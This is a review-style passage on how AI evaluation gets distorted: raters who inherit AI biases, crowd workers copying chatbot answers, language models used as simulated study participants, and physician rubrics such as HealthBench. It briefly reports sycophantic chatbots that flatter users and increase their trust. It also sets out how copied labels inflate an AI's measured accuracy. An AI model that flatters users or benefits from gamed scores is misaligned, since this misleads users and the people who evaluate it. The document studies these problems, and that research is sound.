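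The influence can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by only about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about the same size relative to their starting points.

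Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. People with this advice misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the group that had never had advice. The first group's answers on new samples that were exactly half dark and half light were also biased in the same direction as the AI's errors.

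In a further experiment, participants practised alone first, but their error rate on the critical samples still rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was introduced. Most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

A warning may help a little. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. These were the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong:

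| Group | While the AI was on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any time | 4% | 6% |

The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant in either phase, although a warning had reduced errors in an earlier experiment. The difference between the unwarned group and the group that never had the AI is much stronger evidence, and it replicates the 2023 result.

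These experiments assigned people to groups at random, and the main effects have appeared several times, so the evidence for carry-over is good. But it covers only minutes (the whole 2026 task took about 13), and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed on how long the bias lasts.

### Chatbots outside the experiment

If an AI can shift people's judgement in a few minutes, months of talking to chatbots may shift it further. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. This is weak evidence of influence, because people said "sounds good" long before chatbots.

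The evidence about opinions is better. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The flattery also increased users' trust in the chatbots and their preference for them. A rater who has come to expect flattering answers may score a blunt but useful reply too low. That would affect the measures of sycophancy discussed earlier, but the summary doesn't cover whether the effect extends to rating other people's conversations.

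Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, and they chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the generator's pictures and 38% after. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The shift is modest, but each exposure lasted only a second and a half.

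Raters may also use a chatbot to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website for recruiting research subjects, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The true figure could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this. Use may be lower for tasks that need only a click. The figure also doesn't show how many answers each person copied.

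If raters copied a third of their labels from the AI under test, and the AI agreed with 70% of the labels they chose themselves, it would score ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 100% = 80%. Copying from a different chatbot would raise the score less, depending on how similar the two systems are.

In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browsing agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text. They acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use. They also included items with instructions to choose a particular label, but these catch inattentive people, and a chatbot could easily follow the instructions. Screening raters for agreement with experts could even make the problem worse. If language models agree with trained coders more than crowd workers do, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found, a rater who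 secretly uses one may pass the screening more easily than an honest rater.

### Keeping some raters unassisted

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgement. This keeps the model's label for an item from influencing the annotator's first answer to it. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their first answers still drifted towards the AI's as they saw more of its answers. It is safer for annotators to finish every item before they see any of the AI's labels, and for the developer to score the AI against those first answers.

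In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert then re-examined the items on which people and the model disagreed. The model had caught some cases that people had overlooked, such as a speaker whose remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested that they were vegetarian. This is a good use of a model, but it biases the reference toward the model, because if only disagreements are reviewed, every yes-or-no label that changes will change to match the model's. It also misses mistakes that people and the model share. The expert should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which items were agreements and which were disagreements.

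In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short Polish texts, then labelled without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but labelling took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the model's labels for the next 160 texts. Two people and 40 texts are too few to show that seeing the labels had little influence. The blind round also came second, when the annotators may already have picked up some of the model's labelling patterns.

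A developer can label just a sample of the items blind. If blind work takes 50% longer, doing one item in ten that way adds 5% to the total time. The developer should choose those items at random and give them to people who have not seen the AI's answers to any of the others. In the example at the start of this section, the AI would score about 70% on the blind items and 85% on the rest, and the 15-point gap would show the effect of the suggestions. With 200 blind items, the margin of error on the 70% would be about six points either way. The gap does not show which labels are better, so someone still has to examine a sample of the disputed items without knowing which label came from the AI.

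### Letting people write the criteria

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that unaided labelling has serious faults too. Giving a long answer a single score is hard, and experts tire, miss details and change their criteria as they go. Dietz proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain, and that the AI only checks whether an answer contains it.

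For example, an expert assessing answers about the avocado trade highlights a passage saying that the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups, and writes a note about why it matters. The AI turns the note into a question, which the expert can edit. The expert marks the point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The AI then searches every system's answer for that point and supplies matching quotations, but it may not add criteria of its own.

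This removes the most direct form of copying, because the expert never has to accept or reject the AI's verdict on an answer. It also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a system loses marks for failing to mention crime, anyone can check the passage to see whether the AI overlooked it.

Dietz describes a prototype but reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether its scores are more accurate. The AI systems can still influence the criteria, because experts read the systems' answers while writing the criteria. The experts read the answers in random order with the systems' names hidden. This prevents favouritism, but if every system leaves out the water that avocado farming uses, the expert may not think of it either. Experts can also adjust the weight of each criterion after seeing how the systems rank, which could bring the result closer to their first impressions. They could reduce both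 problems by drafting the criteria from independent sources before reading any AI answers, and by fixing the weights before seeing the ranking.

### When the answer can be checked

Suggestions are most useful when reviewers can check the answer against something other than opinion. For example, a reviewer who looks up a company's emissions figure in a table can use an AI's suggestion to save time without lowering the standard. But people do not always check. Vicente and Matute's participants could see which colour was in the majority, but still followed about a third of the wrong suggestions.

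A developer can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some, as Beck and colleagues did. Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 tables in 100, with ten typing mistakes and ten misunderstandings of the rules. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would correct about eight of the typing mistakes and three of the misunderstandings. If they left the correct labels alone, the AI would appear to be 89% accurate instead of 80%. A developer who had measured those rates could estimate how many mistakes the reviewers missed. At a detection rate of 31%, three corrected misunderstandings imply about ten in total, so around seven are still in the reference.

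## Language models used as simulated participants

Some researchers replace human participants with simulated ones, which are language models prompted to answer as a human subject would. Simulated participants are cheap and answer almost instantly, but the model's training data probably included text about the theory being tested, and perhaps about the experiment itself.

### How a simulated study works

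The researcher gives the model a description of an imaginary person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and the instructions a human subject would see. The researcher records the model's answer, then repeats this with other descriptions and with each version of the experiment. The difference between the average answers to two versions is the simulated effect, which the researcher can compare with the effect in people.

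A "digital twin" is a simulated participant based on a real person's interviews or earlier survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that built twins of about 1,000 people and tested them on a large American survey. The twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, a score of 85% would mean the twins matched 68%.

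Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated participants:

- **Validate, then simulate.** Researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then use the model alone in related settings.
- **Simulate, then validate.** Researchers try out many ideas on a model and test the promising ones on people.
- **Statistical calibration.** Researchers collect human and simulated answers together and use the human ones to correct the others.

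The second approach can be useful even if the simulation is inaccurate. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants' reasoning to find badly written survey questions. One question was how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" and explained that they might not recognise it, which showed that the question mixed up exposure with the ability to detect it. A researcher can see that fault without knowing how many real people would answer "rarely".

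### Where a theory can enter

The first approach needs evidence that the model resembles people, and a theory can influence that evidence in three places. The cab problem shows how:

| Place | What may happen |
|---|---|
| The model's training text | The model has read the problem and its textbook answer, so it says 41% |
| The schooling of the human sample | The people used for comparison have studied statistics, so they say 41% |
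| The scoring key | The researcher treats 41% as the sign of a good simulation |

The simulation could then pass perfectly even though every human participant had learned Bayes's rule. The same could happen with the self-interest model if the human sample consisted of economics students, who behave more selfishly than other students. Participants recruited online may also get their answers from a chatbot, in which case the researcher is partly comparing one language model with another.

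Hullman and colleagues list several studies that treat agreement with economic theory as evidence of a good simulation. In one, James Brand and colleagues found that simulated customers bought less of a product as its price rose, as the theory predicts. This is a reasonable minimum test, because real customers usually do the same. But a model that had learned the theory from textbooks would pass whether or not people behaved that way, so treating a pass as evidence that the model resembles people is circular.

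Brand and colleagues also thought it promising that demand did not fall at every price increase, because this left room to discover new behaviour. They may be right, but if agreement with the theory and departures from it both count as evidence for the simulation, no result can count against the simulation. Only human answers to the same questions can show which departures are realistic.

### Simulated effects that people do not show

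Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of human participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But where the human studies had found no significant effect, the simulations produced one 68% to 83% of the time.

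A significant simulated result is therefore almost no help in deciding whether people would show the effect. Simulations produce one with probability 0.73 to 0.81 if the human study found the effect and 0.68 to 0.83 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is between about 0.9 and 1.2. If a researcher has 100 ideas and ten are right, the simulations would give significant results for about eight of the right ones and between 61 and 75 of the wrong ones.

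The calculation is rough, because some of the human studies probably missed real effects. Cui and colleagues also suggest that simulated data may be less noisy. Even so, their simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones, and findings on sensitive subjects such as race and gender replicated much less often.

Simulated participants' answers also tend to vary too little, which makes effects look larger. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If two groups of people differ by half a point on average and their answers have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5. If a simulation reproduces the half-point difference but its answers have a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, d is 2.

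The size of simulated effects can still be informative. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments that had measured 469 effects in 119,330 Americans. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4 overestimated the effects here too, but a correlation can be high even when the predictions are too large, since doubling all of them would not change it. A researcher could therefore use such a model to choose which of several messages to try first, but not to decide whether any of them works.

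### More rational than people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used a set of 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. One simple rational rule is to take the option with the higher expected value, here the gamble, worth $6 on average. The researchers asked several models to reason step by step and predict what people would choose.

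GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule but at only 0.61 with the choices people actually made. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule. When told to make the choices itself, as a participant would, GPT-4o made choices that correlated at 0.90 with the rule. A researcher who judged realism by agreement with the theory would have rated these simulations very highly, although such close agreement was a sign here that they were unrealistic.

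A model can become less rational without becoming more humanlike. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the expected-value rule fell from 0.93 to 0.41, but its correlation with people's choices also fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. In some answers it seems to have ignored the probabilities altogether, which is not how people depart from the rule.

Human judges may not notice the problem when asked whether a simulation seems realistic. In a second task, the models saw what someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. A simulated person who always took the better gamble might therefore seem believable.

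Those models are now old, and newer ones have changed in different ways on different tasks. Bini and Jin (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks about beliefs, large, advanced models often gave the rational answer. If this pattern holds for the cab problem, which is about belief, a more advanced model may be a worse substitute for someone who has never studied probability. The humanlike answers about preferences are also hard to interpret, since models may have learned them from textbooks, which describe people's biases as well as the rules those biases violate.

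A similar problem arises when a model knows more than the people it simulates. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, repeated four kinds of human study with models of different sizes. Larger models gave more realistic results in three of them. In the fourth, which used general-knowledge questions, they did no better and if anything worse, because some gave answers more accurate than ordinary people would give.

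### Simulated economists and shopkeepers

A researcher might try to control for training by describing some simulated participants as experts and others as laypeople. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, tested whether this works using the "Asian disease" problem, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people and respondents choose between programmes to fight it. People's choices depend on whether the wording mentions lives saved or lives lost, a framing effect. Some earlier research suggests that expertise in economics weakens this effect.

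The simulated layperson was John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. The simulated economist had the same description, except that Lin was a professor of economics. A third version had no description. In one scenario, Program A would save 200 of 600 people, and Program B would result in 400 deaths. These outcomes are identical, so someone unaffected by the wording should have no preference. The researchers asked each version about 15 such scenarios, ten times each, which gave 150 answers per version for each of four models.

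The researchers expected the economist persona to show a weaker framing effect than the shopkeeper persona. They also expected the shopkeeper, but not the economist, to resemble the version with no description. Only GPT-4o Mini's results matched both expectations. With Mistral 7B, all three versions behaved similarly. With DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more susceptible to framing than the shopkeeper. With Gemma2 9B, the economist was closer to the version with no description than to the shopkeeper.

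Changing someone's job in a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to simulate training. GPT-4o Mini's success is also weak evidence, because the researchers compared its answers with what earlier research led them to expect, not with real economists' and shopkeepers' answers to the same questions. A model trained on text saying that economists resist framing could reproduce that pattern even if the claim were false. Hullman and colleagues describe a related problem with demographic groups. When researchers asked models to answer as members of a group, the answers were often closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said.

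### Centaur and the meaning of a good prediction

Developers can train a model on people's actual choices instead of relying on descriptions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*, using about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. They later wrote that the model could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They tested it on participants and entire experiments left out of its training. The new experiments are the harder test, because a new participant in a familiar experiment will often behave like the earlier ones.

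The "two-step task", one of the tasks, shows what the predictions can and cannot establish. Each first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, where the player may win a reward. Suppose a player wins after a first choice leads to the less likely stage. A "model-free" player repeats that choice because a reward followed it. A "model-based" player works out that the other first choice is more likely to lead back to that stage, and switches. Some people mostly use one strategy, and others mix the two.

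According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's average error in predicting people's choices on this task was 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A model that always gave that choice a probability of about 60% would have an error of 0.51, while guessing between two options gives 0.69. When Centaur played the task by itself, it also reproduced the human spread of model-free and model-based play, so it had learned people's less successful strategy as well as the better one. A model that followed a textbook rule would not have learned both.

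But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices in the model-based way. It can reproduce the pattern that planning leaves in people's choices without planning as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, even data that didn't come from humans. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also disputes, with counterexamples, the claim that Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment.

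Accurate prediction does not reveal the process behind a choice, as critics rightly say. This may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast choices, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to use Centaur's agreement as support for a theory of reasoning, because Centaur learned its answers from human subjects. If some of those subjects had studied the theory, the training data would include answers they had been taught, and the researcher would be counting those answers a second time.

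### Tests from 2026

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents HumanStudy-Bench, a set of 12 well-known experiments rebuilt for language models. It covers 45 hypotheses, all with some support from later human studies. The researchers tested ten models with four kinds of prompt: no description, an instruction to act as a participant, demographic details, and a full life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

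One score measures whether the simulated and human results lead to the same conclusion. In its simplest form, it uses the probability that an effect exists, given each set of data. If the human data make the effect 95% probable and the simulated data make it 10% probable, the score is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

The average scores of the 40 combinations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. The best combination scored only 0.29 on a separate measure of whether effects were the right size, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the human study had found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, excluding human effects close to zero.

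The models also often failed to reproduce the framing effect in the Asian disease problem. People switched between the safe and the risky programme when the wording changed, while the simulated participants often chose the safe one with both wordings. The problem is so famous that the models' training data very probably described the effect. Training on a description of an effect therefore does not guarantee that a model will show it.

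Telling a model to act as a participant did not improve the conclusion score on average. Demographic details raised it by 0.034, and life stories added almost nothing because they raised scores on some hypotheses and lowered them on others. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest models might do better. The researchers chose effects that later evidence supported, so the benchmark mainly tests whether models find real effects. It provides much less evidence about false effects, which were very common in Cui and colleagues' simulations.

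Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with individual people in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British participants to give their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participants read three Reddit comments about each subject and gave their opinions again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality and initial opinion.

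| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama 3.3 was significantly biased in one direction. But positive and negative errors can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, yet its error for individuals averaged 0.82 points. The models' simulated opinions changed more often than people's opinions did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Most of the models also chose the neutral answer too often.

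The simulations also depended on each person's initial opinion. Without it, all six models failed, even with the demographic and personality details. Many people kept their initial opinion after reading the comments, so a model that repeated that opinion would often have been right.

A model trained to simulate participants can do much better than a general-purpose one. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Chiron partly on artificial respondents whose answers were constructed to match the published averages, spread and effects of 63 experiments. On experiments left out of the training, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of comparisons. Its average error in Cohen's d was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models.

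This shows that much of the exaggeration can be removed. But Chiron was trained on published results, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. If the published effects are too large, Chiron will have learned to predict inflated effects. Its test experiments came from the same group of psychology and management journals, so they could not reveal the error.

### Separating simulation from recall

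When a model's answers closely match people's, the simplest explanation is that the model remembers text it was trained on. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios, all taken from earlier psychology studies. GPT-3.5 might have judged the scenarios as people do, or it might have learned the ratings from text about those studies. Researchers rarely check for this by using new scenarios. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing models with people found only one that did.

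Unpublished studies are the most direct test of memorisation. The exception in that review was the earlier version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' work, which found that GPT-4's predictions were still accurate for experiments that had not been published or posted by the end of its training data. GPT-4 cannot have memorised those results, but it may have drawn on theories it already knew.

*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* uses a related method, comparing models trained before a study's publication with models trained after it. If memory of the study matters, the later models should make smaller errors. But the later models may also be better in general, so an improvement would be ambiguous, and finding no improvement would be more informative.

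Changing a problem's numbers or wording can help distinguish a remembered answer from a learned rule. Suppose that 30% of the cabs are Blue and the witness is right 70% of the time. Bayes's rule gives (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30), which is 50%. An answer of 41% comes from the textbook version, 50% from applying the rule, and 70% from trusting the witness, as many untrained people do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai took a similar precaution by writing new material for three of their four studies, including a new version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment.

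Cases where people break a rule of rational choice distinguish a realistic simulation from a rational one, but a model could reproduce the famous cases from textbooks. Less famous details are harder to imitate. In the Osnabrück experiment on the Allais problem, the subjects who broke the independence axiom were at first split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. A model repeating the textbook account would probably produce far more of Allais's pattern.

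**Samples with measured schooling** test whether a model can simulate people who have not learned a theory. The researcher would give the same new questions to real economists and shopkeepers, and to simulated versions of both. If the simulated shopkeepers answered like the real economists, the model's training text would probably be influencing their answers. Including real people would also correct the main weakness of the *CoBRA* test, which had no human answers for comparison.

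Passing any of these tests on a few convenient questions does not show that a model will do well on others. Hullman and colleagues describe a solution by Benjamin Manning and John Horton, who first define a set of possible experiments, for instance by varying the number of players and the amount of money in a game. They then collect human answers for a random sample of these experiments, using part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. The result applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the games, but not to experiments outside it.

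### Correcting a simulation with human answers

A model with a small average error can still be an unsafe replacement for human participants. Suppose a model overestimates Democrats' donations to charity by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2. With equal numbers of each, its overall average would be correct, but its estimate of the gap between the parties would be wrong by $4. Hullman and colleagues cite an example in which labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

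Statistical calibration deals with this by measuring the model's errors on real people. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group)

The number λ is the weight researchers give the simulation. They choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If λ were zero, they would use only the human answers.

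For example, suppose 100 people each decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and they give $4.00 on average. A model simulating those same 100 people gives $3.00, and simulating 10,000 others from the same population it gives $3.20. With λ equal to 1, the estimate is

$4.00 − ($3.00 − $3.20) = $4.20

The simulated participants give a dollar too little, but that error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The model also predicts that the 100 people were slightly less generous than the population they came from, so the estimate rises by 20 cents.

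The method fails if the model learned the 100 people's answers during training. It might then reproduce their average of $4.00 exactly while still predicting $3.20 for everyone else. The estimate would be $4.00 − ($4.00 − $3.20) = $3.20, so the method would correct none of the model's error.

How much the simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. If r is the correlation between simulated and human answers, and the simulated group is very large, n people plus the simulation are about as useful as n / (1 − r²) people alone. With 100 people, that is about 530 for a correlation of 0.9, but only 114 for a correlation of 0.35. Actual gains have been closer to the lower figure. In a study of moral dilemmas by David Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 human decisions.

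Calibration corrects the model towards the people in the sample, so it also reproduces the effects of any training those people have had. Suppose 60 of the 100 people had studied economics and gave $3.60 on average, while the other 40 gave an average of $4.60. The overall average would still be $4.00. If only 10% of the public has studied economics, and each group gives the same average as in the sample, the public's average would be 0.1 × $3.60 + 0.9 × $4.60 = $4.50. The calibrated estimate of $4.20 would then be too low, and adding more simulated participants would make it look more precise without correcting the error.

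A researcher who has recorded people's schooling can correct for this by giving more weight to the 40 who never studied economics. This assumes that they resemble other people without economics training, which may be untrue if they all attend the same university. If everyone in the sample has studied economics, this reweighting is impossible. The model can still predict what untrained people would do, but the researcher has no answers from untrained people to correct the prediction.

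## Checking AI behaviour against expert judgement

A researcher who uses an AI to simulate the public can check it against people who never studied the theory in question. A developer whose AI gives medical advice can't avoid trained raters in this way, because judging the advice takes medical training. The physicians who check the AI learned from textbooks, journals and guidelines, and the AI has probably read many of the same texts. Agreement between them therefore doesn't rule out that both are repeating the same mistake.

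Suppose a textbook has the correct answers to 90 of 100 medical questions, and a panel of physicians gives the textbook's answer to all 100. One AI also gives the textbook's answer to every question, so it agrees with the panel on all 100 and is right on 90. A second AI corrects five of the textbook's ten errors and otherwise gives the same answers. It is right on 95 questions, but those five corrections reduce its agreement with the panel to 95. If the AIs are scored by agreement with the panel, the less accurate one scores higher.

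### When a test is part of its own answer key

Medical researchers call an extreme form of this problem "incorporation bias". They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that incorporation bias occurs when the test under study is part of the reference standard. This often happens when the reference is a doctor's opinion, because the doctor has usually seen the test result.

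Suppose doctors decide whether a patient has a disease by taking the majority verdict of three signs, each of which is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A study then scores the first sign against the doctors' diagnosis. The sign disagrees with the diagnosis only when both of the other signs disagree with it, which happens this often:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.21

The sign therefore seems 79% accurate instead of 70%. If the doctors replaced it with a coin toss, the coin would disagree with the diagnosis 29% of the time, so it would seem 71% accurate.

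The problem is common in some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included the older test used for comparison, which would make the older test look better than it was.

A theory can also supply part of the standard used to test it. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine sort stroke patients into syndromes, partly by the appearance of the tongue. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies of how well tongue signs identify those syndromes, and found that the reference diagnoses either included the tongue signs or did not clearly exclude them. Good agreement between the tongue signs and the reference diagnoses may therefore show only that practitioners follow their own definitions.

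An AI can become part of its own reference if experts see its answers first or if it drafts their rubric. An AI that only shares a textbook with the experts contributes nothing to their verdict, but it still makes the same mistakes as they do. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two tests using an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in how well the tests detected illness and recognised health were badly biased only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Physicians may therefore rank two language models fairly if both learned from similar text, even if both scores are too high. They are less likely to be fair to a system that learned from patients' later health instead of from books.

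The same evidence can also mislead both the AI and the experts. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses AI used to detect disease at the tips of tooth roots. Researchers may score this AI against dentists' readings of the same x-ray. If the disease does not show on the x-ray, the AI and the dentists will both miss it, and their agreement will count as a success. The comparison is fair if the developer claims only that the AI finds the dark patches dentists see, but not if the developer claims that it finds the disease.

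### Where experts can learn from their mistakes

The value of a panel's opinion depends on whether its members have also learned from experience. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly examined fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly examined fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. Shanteau concluded that the choice of fields explained the conflicting findings. Experts tend to do well when problems are predictable and repetitive and when they can find out whether they were right.

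Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate, and that experience can provide such feedback only if the task is predictable. They also warn against treating a style of reasoning as the mark of an expert. The warning applies even more to language models, which can imitate an expert's style without the expert's record of success.

| Field | What experts can find out | When |
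|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Whether the event happened | Days to months |
| Machine-learning experiments | Whether a method improved the score | Hours to days |
| Primary care | Whether some patients recovered, though others never return | Days to years |
| Ethics | How people reacted to advice, but not whether it was right | No agreed test |
| Decision theory | Whether a calculation is correct, but not which theory to follow | At once for calculations, no agreed test for theories |

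### Physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a widely used test of AI models' medical answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading answers in HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each answer against the criteria.

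OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians and found, by its measure, that they agreed 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two of them answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so Cohen's kappa for the physicians is a little under 0.4.

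The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. That may be because physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not what the best treatment was. Medical training may also have taught them the same way of responding to uncertainty, in which case their agreement would not show that the response was right.

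GPT-4.1 therefore seems to apply the criteria about as well as another physician would, but as with any rubric, this does not show that the criteria are good. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench has no formal link to the medical evidence, and proposes generating rubrics from official guidelines instead. Guidelines are often better evidence than one physician's opinion because they can be based on clinical trials. But physicians and language models have read the guidelines too, so if a guideline is wrong, both may repeat its mistake.

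Physicians can also write criteria that are medically correct but score answers poorly. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied criteria in a newer version of HealthBench that bundle several requirements together. If a criterion gives six points for doing "at least one" of three things, an answer that does one of them gets all six, but it would get only two if the criterion were split into three. Splitting such criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them. It did not change the ranking of the six models tested, so the flaw matters more for judging whether a model is good enough than for choosing between models.

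### Expert ratings and patients' health

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, compared experts' opinions with what happened to patients. The clinics use AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from the study and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI tool. When GPT-4.1 reviewed records, the reductions were 19% and 22%. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or it may have favoured advice from a closely related model. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a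 difference that was not statistically significant.

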